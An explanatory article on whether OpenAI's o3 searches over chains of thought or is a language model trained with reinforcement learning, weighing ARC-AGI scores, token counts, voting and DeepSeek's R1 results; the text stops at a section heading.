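# Is OpenAI's o3 just a language model or a program-search system?

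## OpenAI's o3, its ARC-AGI score and the two accounts of how it works

o3 is an artificial intelligence model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 20 December 2024. It is a "reasoning model": before it answers a question, it writes out intermediate working. Its predecessor o1 had appeared three months earlier and also worked this way. What drew attention to o3 was its score on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles that people find easy and that earlier language models had mostly failed. François Chollet, who designed the puzzles, thought the score needed a special explanation, and proposed that o3 searches through many possible lines of reasoning while it answers. Researchers at OpenAI described the o-series more plainly, as language models that the company had trained further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI published very little about the design, so outsiders have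 had to argue from scores, costs and a handful of short public statements.

Two OpenAI models have been called o3. The one tested in December 2024 was never released and is called o3-preview. OpenAI released another o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the tested model, according to an update at the top of ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, wrote the article to report the result.

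### How a language model answers a question

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from an enormous body of text to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a given text. For example, given the question "A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes, so when does it arrive?", the model puts some probability on "11", some on "10", and a little on each of thousands of other tokens. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in to get the next token. This loop is called autoregressive generation. The stage of learning from text is called pretraining, and the resulting model is called the base model.

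A model that answers the train question immediately has only a token or two to get it right. It tends to do better if it first writes that 85 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes, that an hour after 9:40 is 10:40, and that 25 minutes after that is 11:05. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. The model still produces one token at a time, but each step it writes becomes input for the later ones.

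Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of improving those chains. The developer has the model attempt the question many times, rewards the attempts that end in 11:05, and adjusts the network so that similar text becomes more likely. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* points out that the method works best in mathematics and programming, where a solution is verifiably right or wrong. Developers had also trained ordinary chatbots with RL, but that training relied mostly on human feedback.

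Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. There are two different ways to use more of it on the train question. The model can write a longer chain, perhaps doing the sum again by another route, or someone can run the model ten times and take the most common answer, which is called a majority vote. Ericsson (2024), in *what is o1; why is it a big deal?*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that o1 improved steadily with more RL and also with "more time spent thinking". Much of the later argument about o3 is about what that extra time consisted of.

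### The puzzles and the scores

ARC-AGI-1, the version that o3-preview took, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, then one more input for which the solver must produce the output. In a simple invented example, every input contains a closed grey outline, and every output is the same grid with the inside of the outline coloured yellow. The solver must infer this rule and apply it to the new input. The real puzzles use equally basic notions of objects, boundaries and spatial relations.

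A language model receives the grids as text. In the o3 test, the short instruction that went with them was to look for the "common rule" that turns each input into its output. The blogger Zvi reproduces it in *o3, Oh My* from a post by ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt. Brandon McKinzie of OpenAI added that there was no trick in the prompt. McKinzie had written down a format that looked clean, and the team used it.

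Chollet meant the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to measure what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to work out an unfamiliar problem on the spot. A system can do well on many tests because it has seen thousands of similar questions, but ARC-AGI-1 has varied rules and hidden test puzzles, which are supposed to make such preparation useless. On 6 January 2025, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible. He wrote that a system that passes shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", but that one can learn rather little from a pass about how close the system is to a human.

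The headline scores come from the semi-private set, 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps from the public. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o still reached only 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (September 2024) reports that o1-preview, the early version of o1, scored 18% on the semi-private set, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% in about a tenth of the time. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives 32% as the highest score for the o1 models. o3-preview then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% in a second configuration that used about 172 times as much compute, with 1,024 samples per puzzle instead of 6. Only the lower score fell within the public leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit.

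OpenAI trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, about 300 of them, which complicates the comparison with earlier models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected, as Kowatek reports, that a solver "should not need much specific 'training'" on this domain. Responding to similar complaints, Rhythm Garg of OpenAI said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the final model had no extra tuning for ARC-AGI. Three hundred easy examples seem more likely to teach the format than the rules of the hidden puzzles. Still, ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without them when it published, so how much they helped was unknown.

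Grid size is the other complication. Mike Bober-Irizar, in a post that Zvi quotes, observed that language models get much worse at ARC puzzles as the grids grow, while people do not. On enlarged versions of the puzzles with the same solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer. Some of the jump from o1 to o3-preview may therefore come from a better ability to keep track of large grids in text form. That would be a real improvement, but it would not require a search procedure or a new kind of reasoning.

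### Chollet's account

Before the o3-preview result, Chollet already held that an LLM is a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human text. A prompt fetches one of these programs, and the model applies it. In his view, an LLM can therefore do familiar tasks but can't combine old programs into a new one for an unfamiliar task. He had for some time considered "deep learning-guided program search", in which a neural network suggests candidate programs and a search tries them out, the best path to artificial general intelligence. The GPT models' low scores fitted his view of LLMs, but o3-preview's 75.7% did not, so he concluded that it was something more than an LLM of the old kind.

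ARC Prize had already described o1 in a similar way. In its September 2024 article, it speculated that OpenAI was applying "search or backtracking" to o1's reasoning tokens. A month later, ARC Prize's *Beat ARC-AGI Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* stated as fact that o1 used extra compute to search and backtrack over its chain of thought.

Chollet hedged again in his report of 20 December, writing, "For now, we can only speculate about the exact specifics of how o3 works." He suggested that the core mechanism "appears to be" a search over possible chains of thought, "presumably" guided by an evaluator model. By the end of the report he had dropped those qualifiers and wrote that o3 overcomes the old limitation "via a form of LLM-guided natural language program search". Anyone who read only the conclusions would have taken a hypothesis for a finding. Chollet had the scores, token counts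 and prices, but nothing in the report suggests that he had seen the code.

An interview with Chollet came out on 9 January 2025. According to the episode notes in Metacast's *Francois Chollet* (2025), it was recorded at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, when he already knew the o3 result but could not mention it. The chapter titles for the part on o1 include "Search-Based Chain of Thought vs. Standard Forward Pass" and "Logarithmic Gains with Deeper Search". The interview is therefore evidence that Chollet was discussing o1 in terms of search before the o3 announcement, and it cannot be a response to anything OpenAI's staff wrote afterwards.

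### What OpenAI's researchers and others wrote

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, posted a thread about o3 on the day of the announcement. McAleese wrote that o1 "is 'just' a LLM trained with reinforcement learning" and that o3 "is powered by further scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1". McAleese introduced the thread as a summary of what OpenAI had shared in its livestream, and credited the description of o1 to the company's September blog post. Chollet's report appeared the same day, but there is no evidence that the thread was a rebuttal of it.

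Other OpenAI staff gave similar accounts. Jason Wei attributed the speed of progress from o1 to o3 to a "new paradigm of RL on chain of thought to scale inference compute" (inference means running a trained model). These employees were in a position to know, so their accounts carry more weight than an outsider's guess, but they were writing promotional posts of a few sentences each. McAleese described how OpenAI made the model but not how OpenAI ran it on the ARC puzzles, where the more expensive configuration cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

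People outside OpenAI disagreed on the day, and none of them based their opinions on inside knowledge. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought that o1 and o3 could be "just the forward passes from one language model". A forward pass is one run of the network to get the next token. The researcher who posts as davidad asserted that o1 does no tree search when it answers, because training had distilled the benefit of search into the model, but wrote of o3 that "we don't know". Zvi judged Chollet's account plausible but unconfirmed, and thought it just as likely that o3 was "deeply similar to o1, only better".

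Denny Zhou, of the reasoning team at Google DeepMind, went further and called the combination of search with current RL methods a "dead end". Zhou found it beautiful that a language model's reasoning comes out "in an autoregressive way", with no need to search among possible continuations. This is an opinion about which line of research will succeed, from someone at a competing laboratory, and is not direct evidence of what OpenAI had built.

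In April 2024, five months before o1 appeared, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that adding reasoning to an AI model would mean that it "searches over possible answers", according to Unique Tokens' *OpenAI and Meta ready new AI models capable of ‘reasoning’* (2024). On 19 March 2025, in Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), the host asked him about models that reason step by step. LeCun replied that LLMs have no search mechanism of their own, so developers have to "bolt" one on, for example by generating a great many answers and having "a separate system that picks which one is good". He thought this a poor way to reason. He said chain of thought makes a model spend more computation on a question and works to some extent, but "you don't actually get real reasoning out of this". He named neither o1 nor o3 in that answer, so his general view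 doesn't settle the dispute and shouldn't be counted as support for Chollet's account of either model.

### Three questions inside one dispute

Chollet and McAleese seem to contradict each other, but much of the apparent conflict comes from running together three separate questions.

One question is what the trained model is, and there is little disagreement about it. McAleese's post describes o3 as a language model that has gone through a great deal of RL. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* likewise describes o3 and its relatives as ordinary pretrained LLMs that then go through an RL stage. Chollet's report also puts an LLM at the centre of the system, though some details were still unknown when o3 was announced, including whether it had a new base model.

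Another question is what procedure ran the model during the test, which can matter as much as the model itself. When ARC Prize gave the puzzles directly to GPT-4o, it solved 5% of the semi-private set and 9% of the public evaluation set. According to ARC Prize, Ryan Greenblatt got 43% on ARC-AGI with the same model by having it write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and automatically checking them against the example pairs. Greenblatt's whole system was clearly a program search, even though GPT-4o itself was just an LLM. So an OpenAI researcher could be right about what o3 is while Chollet was right about what produced the 87.5%.

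The remaining question is what happens inside a single chain of thought. In the train example, a model might write that 9:40 plus 85 minutes is 10:65, notice that this isn't a valid time, go back, and arrive at 11:05. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduces a conversation with OpenAI researchers about how o1 uses "chains of thought and backtracking" to work through problems. Many people would call this a search, because the model tries one path, drops it and takes another. Yet it is also ordinary autoregressive generation throughout, with no outside program choosing between branches. Whether to call it "search" is partly a matter of definition, but Chollet's account also depends on a question of fact, which is whether OpenAI ran a separate evaluator that scored the branches.

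## Search run outside the model: what it would involve and what the test records show

A search outside the language model requires a program that calls the model many times and a way to judge the outputs. Chollet's description of o3 draws on two established kinds of search, one that tries out complete programs and one that explores a tree of partial solutions.

### Program search: Greenblatt's method

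Ryan Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes a larger version of the method behind the 43% result. GPT-4o receives a puzzle's grids as images and text, along with worked examples that Greenblatt wrote by hand. It reasons about the rule and then writes a Python program to carry it out. For the invented puzzle in which the inside of a grey outline turns yellow, one program might colour every empty cell yellow, another only the cells inside the outline, and another a three-by-three block in the middle of the grid.

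Greenblatt's code collects about 5,000 such programs for each puzzle and runs them on the example inputs. The program that colours every empty cell gives the wrong output, so the code rejects it. The code then picks the 12 most promising programs, shows GPT-4o what each one produced, and asks for corrections, which yields about 3,000 more programs. Finally, it takes the programs that fit all the examples, runs them on the test input, and takes a majority vote among their outputs, because a wrong program can fit the examples by luck. For instance, the block program would pass if every example outline happened to enclose a central three-by-three block.

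Greenblatt's method got 50% on 100 puzzles from the public evaluation set, with a standard error of five points. Before the correction step, the score was 37%. With his best prompt alone, each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, and he estimated that he would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50% without corrections.

The Python interpreter checks the programs here. Running a program shows without error whether it fits the examples, but not whether it captures the intended rule. ARC Prize noted in its article on o1 that accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of compute as long as a search has an external check of this kind. ARC Prize also thought OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy looked very similar to Greenblatt's results.

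### Tree search: AlphaZero

Greenblatt's code evaluates only complete programs, whereas a tree search also evaluates partial solutions and uses the results to decide what to explore next. The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

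AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a board position and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move. The other is a value, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from -1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network learned both from games that AlphaZero played against itself. To choose a move, AlphaZero runs many simulations, each of which follows one line of play down a growing tree of positions. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, write out the selection rule. At each position, the simulation takes the move with the highest

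Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, and n is the number of times the search has tried this move from that position. C sets the weight on exploration and grows slowly during the search.

Suppose C is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits, so it scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.57. Move B has a lower average value of 0.4 and a probability of 0.3, but only 10 visits, so it scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 10/11, or about 0.67. The next simulation tries B. If B keeps giving poor results, its average falls and its exploration bonus shrinks, and the search returns to A.

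When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update the average for each move that led there. In competitive play, AlphaZero chooses the move with the most visits. Zahavy and colleagues report that AlphaZero is about 1,000 points weaker on the Elo chess rating scale if it follows the network's move probabilities without searching. A player 1,000 points behind loses almost every game. So search can greatly strengthen even a well-trained network, at least in chess.

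### Chollet's hypothesis in these terms

In Chollet's account of o3, the program is the chain of thought. For the outline puzzle, it might read "find the closed outline and colour everything inside it yellow". The LLM both proposes this program and executes it by writing the output grid token by token. Greenblatt used Python for the execution step. A separate evaluator helps choose among chains. Chollet wrote that the process was "perhaps not too dissimilar" to AlphaZero's tree search. Taken literally, the comparison would make an unfinished chain of thought a board position and the next reasoning step a move. The LLM's probabilities would supply P and the evaluator the values.

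In his report, Chollet describes two ways this differs from the program search he had long recommended. First, nobody can run a natural-language program and observe the result directly. Another model has to judge it, and may go wrong on unfamiliar tasks. Second, the system can't teach itself to write and judge such programs the way AlphaZero taught itself chess, because it depends on chains of thought that human experts have written and labelled. Chollet gives no source for this second claim.

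The first difference matters less on ARC than it would elsewhere, because every puzzle comes with solved examples. A model can apply its own rule to an example input, write out the result and compare it with the correct output within one chain of thought. It may make mistakes that running Python code would avoid, but it needs no separate evaluator.

Chess also has a fixed set of legal moves, which language lacks. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), Nathan Lambert argued that an AlphaZero-style search over text would be very tricky. The model would have to reliably produce reasoning one step at a time, while another component branched off and checked each step. This is a reason to doubt that OpenAI used such a search, though a well-funded laboratory could have made it work.

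Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University made a related guess about o1 two months before the o3 announcement. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical version of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, built on a language model, where each move is a piece of chain of thought. During training, RL on problems with known answers teaches the system how valuable different moves are. When it answers a question, the system may refine those estimates for that question before settling on a chain. The group called this speculation and said it didn't know what mechanism o1 used.

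The group's experiments do not test the guess directly. o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 small block-stacking problems, against 62.6% for the best ordinary LLM, but better training could explain that without any search. More relevantly, the number of reasoning tokens o1-preview used did not track the number of states a search would have to examine. This makes a systematic search through arrangements of blocks unlikely, but it is less informative about a search through verbal strategies, which is what the group had proposed.

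### What the token counts show

Chollet's main evidence for a search was that o3-preview could use tens of millions of tokens on a single puzzle, which he attributed to the enormous number of paths the search had to explore. One can check this explanation by dividing the token totals that ARC Prize published by the number of samples.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Total tokens | Tokens per sample | Listed cost | Cost per million tokens |
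|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 33.5 million | about 56,000 | $2,680 | $80 |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | about 56,000 | $456,000 | $80 |
| Public (400) | 6 | 111 million | about 46,000 | $66,772 | about $600 |
| Public (400) | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | about 23,000 | $760,000 | $80 |

On the semi-private set of 100 tasks, o3 used 33.5 million tokens with 6 samples per task and 5.7 billion with 1,024 samples per task. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the high-compute configuration used about 170 times as many tokens because it took about 170 times as many samples. Tokens per sample should have risen if the extra compute had gone into a deeper search for each sample, and fallen if the samples had been branches of one tree, because the model would have written any shared opening text only once.

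The public rows do not fit this pattern, because the count falls from about 46,000 tokens per sample in the smaller run to about 23,000 in the larger one. Branches with shared text could cause the drop, but it would be odd for them to appear on only one set of puzzles. A simpler possibility is that the larger run took about half the stated number of samples, since 9.5 billion tokens would be enough for about 514 samples per puzzle at 46,000 tokens each. ARC Prize does not explain the difference.

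One of the public costs also looks wrong. At $80 per million tokens, 111 million tokens should cost about $8,900, but the table lists $66,772. ARC Prize repriced the table in March 2025 and again in December 2025, and may have missed this row the second time.

Even the semi-private figures do not rule out a search. Each 56,000-token sample could contain a small search of fixed size. The totals might also leave out discarded text. Valmeekam and colleagues had raised this problem with o1, because they could not tell whether the billed reasoning tokens covered all the computation or only the chain the system selected.

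The times in ARC Prize's table are also puzzling. The six-sample run is listed at 1.3 minutes per puzzle. A single chain would have to run at about 700 tokens per second to write 56,000 tokens in that time, which is several times the usual speed of large models in 2024. Parallel work inside each sample could explain this, but so could averaging the time over many puzzles run at once. The 1,024-sample run is listed at 13.8 minutes per puzzle, which implies an ordinary speed of 67 tokens per second.

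Lambert made a similar calculation on the day of the announcement, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). He divided a cost of roughly $5,000 per puzzle by o1's price of $60 per million tokens and got about 80 million tokens per answer. No model could write a single chain that long, and he thought this was why people had started to speculate about search. But the total was spread over 1,024 samples, so each would be about 78,000 tokens, a length a model could plausibly write in a single chain. He corrected this to about 55,000 after noticing the published token counts. He concluded that the results did not require tree search, and that the simplest explanation was o1's design and training on a larger scale.

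Lambert had earlier believed that o1 used a verifier to check each reasoning step at test time, but he had changed his mind by early December. He also cautioned against reading too much into OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy rising with test-time compute, since OpenAI could have produced such a chart by sampling many answers to each question, grouping them by length and plotting each group's accuracy. His case makes tree search unnecessary as an explanation, but OpenAI could still have used it.

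### How the samples became one answer

OpenAI did not disclose how it turned 6 or 1,024 samples into a final answer. Lambert assumed a majority vote, because the research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1, worked that way.

Suppose each sample has a 40% chance of giving the correct grid, and no single wrong grid has more than a 10% chance. With six samples the vote is unreliable, because in almost a quarter of cases the correct grid will appear only once or not at all. With 1,024 samples, the correct grid will get about 410 votes and the most common wrong grid at most about 100, so the correct grid is practically certain to win. But if the model gives one particular wrong grid 45% of the time, and the correct grid still 40%, the wrong grid will get about 460 votes and usually win. Taking more samples makes this more likely. A good evaluator could still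 pick out the correct grid.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows how much the benefit of voting varied for o1. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one sample and 83% with a vote among 64 samples. On the biology questions in GPQA, a test of expert scientific knowledge, voting lowered its score from 69.2% to 68.4%.

OpenAI also reported an AIME score of 93%, which it got by taking 1,000 samples and ranking them with "a learned scoring function". At a programming olympiad, it again used a scoring function, along with test cases, to choose which programs to submit. The chosen programs earned 213 points, and OpenAI estimated that random submissions would have earned 156. So three months before o3-preview's result, OpenAI had an evaluator that could choose among finished answers, and it may have used one on ARC.

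Such an evaluator would support part of Chollet's account but would not amount to an AlphaZero-style search. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats voting and verification over completed samples as a different kind of algorithm from search over partial states, and warns against comparing them as if only the compute budget mattered. *Learning to Reason Across* (2025) describes another way to combine samples, in which a small model reads several together and writes a final answer. This method beat plain majority voting by 8% on a mathematics benchmark.

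The opening post of *o3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI "must be doing more than" taking o3-preview's most common answer, given how much compute it had used. The discussion also included the argument that even the six-sample configuration did far better than o1, and that six attempts are too few to explain such a gain, even with a very good verifier to pick the best one.

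That is a sound objection to the idea that o3-preview was just o1 plus a vote. It doesn't show that o3-preview used tree search, because a stronger base model, a possibility raised in the same discussion, would also explain the gain. The extra samples need to account only for the smaller rise from 75.7% to 87.5%. A vote could produce that rise if, on about a dozen puzzles, the correct grid was the most common answer but not common enough to win reliably among six samples.

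### ARC Prize's later table and the released o3

A month after the announcement, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) listed o1 as "no search" and o3-preview as "search + sampling" in a table of reasoning systems. By search, ARC Prize meant trying several continuations in parallel at each step of a chain, and by sampling it meant generating several whole chains. Its earlier article on deep learning and program synthesis had stated as fact that o1 searched, so ARC Prize had reversed its position on o1 while still saying that o3-preview searched.

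The article acknowledges that because o1 and o3 are closed, "we're forced to rely on speculation". The test records support the sampling part of the o3-preview label, but the only evidence they offer for the search part is the scores. In the same table, o1 averaged 22,000 tokens per puzzle at its highest setting and scored 35%. Each o3-preview sample was about two and a half times as long, so some of the improvement may have come from longer chains of thought. In June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still listed the use of tree search in o1 and o3 as "Unknown".

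The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 may offer only a limited test of what the model could do without the special configuration. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it returned answers for only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At the high setting it returned too few answers for a reliable score.

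These scores are well below o3-preview's 75.7%, but the two systems differed in several ways. The released o3 is a different model, which OpenAI tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI said the released version did not offer as much test-time compute as o3-preview had used. It also had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC puzzles, although the model's training data probably included some of them from public material.

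The effect of the ARC training is especially hard to judge because OpenAI did not explain how it used the puzzles. Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether the puzzles were ordinary training text or material for RL. One commenter suspected RL because leaving out 25% of the puzzles looks like keeping some back to check progress. If so, o3-preview would have practised solving ARC puzzles with long chains of thought and earned rewards for correct grids, which would probably have helped it more than just reading the solutions.

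ARC Prize suggested that the released o3 might also use "advanced sampling", because systems that write a single chain usually levelled off at around 30% on ARC-AGI-1. It called this speculative, and training a model to reason better in a single chain could have the same effect. The 53% score shows that a model without direct ARC training could do much better than o1. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the remaining gap to o3-preview came from the model, the number of samples or practice on ARC puzzles.

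## Search learned inside one model: reinforcement learning on chains of thought

A language model can also do something like a search without an outside program if it has learned to write its attempts, checks and corrections in a single chain of thought. McAleese's description of o3 as an LLM trained with RL is consistent with this, but it doesn't explain how rewarding final answers could teach a model to search.

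### How a correct answer rewards a whole chain

Outcome-based RL, the kind of training described earlier for the train question, rewards only the final answer. Researchers often call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A program gives each chain a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the tokens in successful chains more likely and those in failed chains less likely. The updated model writes new chains for the next problems, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

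The size of each adjustment depends on how a chain did compared with the others for the same problem. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models, and give this formula for a chain's "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight chains and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct chain gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If seven were correct, each correct chain would get only about +0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65, so a chain with the rarer outcome has a stronger effect. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The full method also limits how much one update can change a token's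 probability and penalises the model for drifting far from an earlier copy of itself.

Every token in a chain gets the same advantage, including the tokens of any mistakes. If a model writes 10:65 before correcting itself to 11:05, RL will make the slip more likely along with the correction. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, defends this apparent flaw. It argues that a model needs to take wrong turns in training to learn to recover from them, and that an evaluator that scored each step would penalise those turns. The team therefore rewarded the final answer and did not use step-by-step value estimates. RL still discourages mistakes that the model fails to catch, because they lead to wrong answers.

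### A search written as one text

The number game Countdown shows what such a chain might look like. Suppose the player must combine 2, 3, 5 and 8 by arithmetic to reach 39, using each number once. A model could write: "8 + 5 = 13, leaving 13, 3 and 2. 13 × 3 = 39, but the 2 is left over, and 39 + 2 and 39 − 2 both miss. Go back to the start. 8 × 5 = 40, leaving 40, 3 and 2. 3 − 2 = 1, and 40 − 1 = 39." This text, which the model produces one token at a time, contains two branches of a search tree, a check on the first and a return to the starting point.

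Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether a language model could learn to do this. They used 12 simple search programs to generate 500,000 written searches for four-number Countdown problems, and trained a small, 250-million-parameter model on them from scratch. Only about 57% of the searches reached the target. They trained a second model on the shortest correct solution to every problem. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems, while the model trained on shortest solutions solved 25.73%, even though it had seen more correct answers.

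The searching model did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from. Its job was harder because it had to do the arithmetic itself, and it made about two arithmetic errors per search. Its choices of which combinations to explore did not closely match those of any one of the 12 programs. Further training that rewarded correct solutions let models solve 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 programs could solve.

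This is good evidence that a model can learn to search within one text, though only in a narrow game and after seeing hundreds of thousands of searches. Du and colleagues argue more generally that a model can keep the same record as a tree search, listing the states it has visited and how promising they looked. The model can write that record into the text it reads when choosing its next token, and so carry out an "implicit search" by ordinary autoregressive generation, with the number of tokens as its search budget. AlphaZero uses a fixed formula to choose which branch to explore, whereas here the choice depends on the network's token probabilities, so the model may lose track of a branch or abandon a good one. Before RL, Du and colleagues trained their model on a small set of examples that included planning, checking and backtracking, so these habits did not come from RL alone.

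### Lambert's argument about o1

In December 2024, Nathan Lambert similarly argued in Interconnects that o1's search took place during RL training. RL tries many chains and makes the successful ones more likely, which is itself a search for ways of reasoning that earn rewards. After training, the model can simply write one long chain. Lambert had seen a small version of this in his work on Tülu 3, an open model. When his team ran RL for longer than was useful, the model started to write things like "wait, let me check that" several times in a chain.

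OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy against test-time compute had seemed to count against this view, because it suggested that OpenAI could turn the amount of search up or down. But if OpenAI had grouped ordinary answers by length, as Lambert suspected, the chart would show only natural variation in the length of o1's chains. Suppose a model answers every question in a set 100 times, and is right in 30% of its short chains and 60% of its long ones. Plotting those two figures gives a rising line, even though nobody told the model to think for longer. As Lambert noted, the comparison needs enough samples of every question at every length, or the groups would contain different questions.

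Lambert guessed that o1's training was partly outcome-based, but that OpenAI also used language models to find where a failed chain had gone wrong and to write a better next step. A reader commenting under the article suggested that a developer could instead run a search during training, write the result as one chain that starts with a poor answer and moves to a better one, and train the model on that chain. The model would then search within its own chain because it had learned from an external search.

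### What DeepSeek's RL produced

DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed in January 2025 that a model could learn a great deal without such help. DeepSeek started from its base model, V3-Base, and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for following a required format. It did not first train the model on example chains, and it used no neural network to judge the reasoning. At each training step the model wrote 16 chains for each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million chains over 10,400 steps.

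During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with one sample per question. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Guo and colleagues say this training encourages "in-context search abilities", so even developers who use no external search sometimes call this behaviour search.

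Extra samples alone did not produce a similar gain in an ordinary LLM. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the same AIME exam, and a majority vote among 64 samples raised this only to 13.4%. The finished R1 model, which went through further stages of training, scored 79.8% with a single sample and 86.7% with a majority vote. R1 also adjusted the length of its chains to the problem, with no outside program setting the amount. On a larger set of competition problems, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

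Before RL began, V3-Base had already been trained on many worked solutions. Some of the web pages in its pretraining data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have picked up o1's habits indirectly. To check this, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1. Its AIME score reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. So RL can produce large gains in a model that was not trained on a reasoning model's output, although this one had learned from a lot of human mathematics.

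DeepSeek also tried an AlphaZero-style tree search and gave it up. The team had the model divide its answers into steps, used a value model to guide the search through them, and trained both models on the results. The team limited how far the search could expand each step to keep the number of possible continuations manageable, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, so repeated rounds did not produce the steady improvement AlphaZero had shown.

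Guo and colleagues caution that their failure does not prove the method can't work, and they accept that tree search can help at test time if a good value model already exists. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into RL training, searching up to about 64 steps deep with 256 tokens per step. Guo and colleagues' work still matters for the dispute over o3 because it shows that a team could match o1 on AIME without tree search, and that Chollet's proposed mechanism would have been difficult to build.

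### OpenAI's open models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) provides the closest published comparison with o3. The gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. According to the card, they are autoregressive transformers, the usual kind of LLM, and OpenAI trained them after pretraining with "similar CoT RL techniques as OpenAI o3" (CoT stands for chain of thought).

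The user sets the amount of reasoning by putting "low", "medium" or "high" in the instructions, and the model writes longer chains at the higher settings. On AIME 2024, without tools, the larger model scored 56.3% at low, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high. These scores come from single samples, without voting or an evaluator. Lambert had also mentioned that OpenAI might have produced its o1 chart with a prompt that controls length, and the gpt-oss results show that such a prompt can produce a similar rising curve.

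This supports McAleese's account of how OpenAI trained the o-series. It is weaker evidence about the ARC test, because by August 2025 "OpenAI o3" normally meant the released model. OpenAI could also have added a separate selection procedure when it ran o3-preview, even if it trained that model similarly.

A model of this kind can still benefit from a separate procedure that selects among its outputs. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) describes a system that generated many programs with gpt-oss-120b, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups. The system reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The same model can therefore search within each chain of thought and also serve as one part of a larger search.

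### Hand-built selection against learned checking

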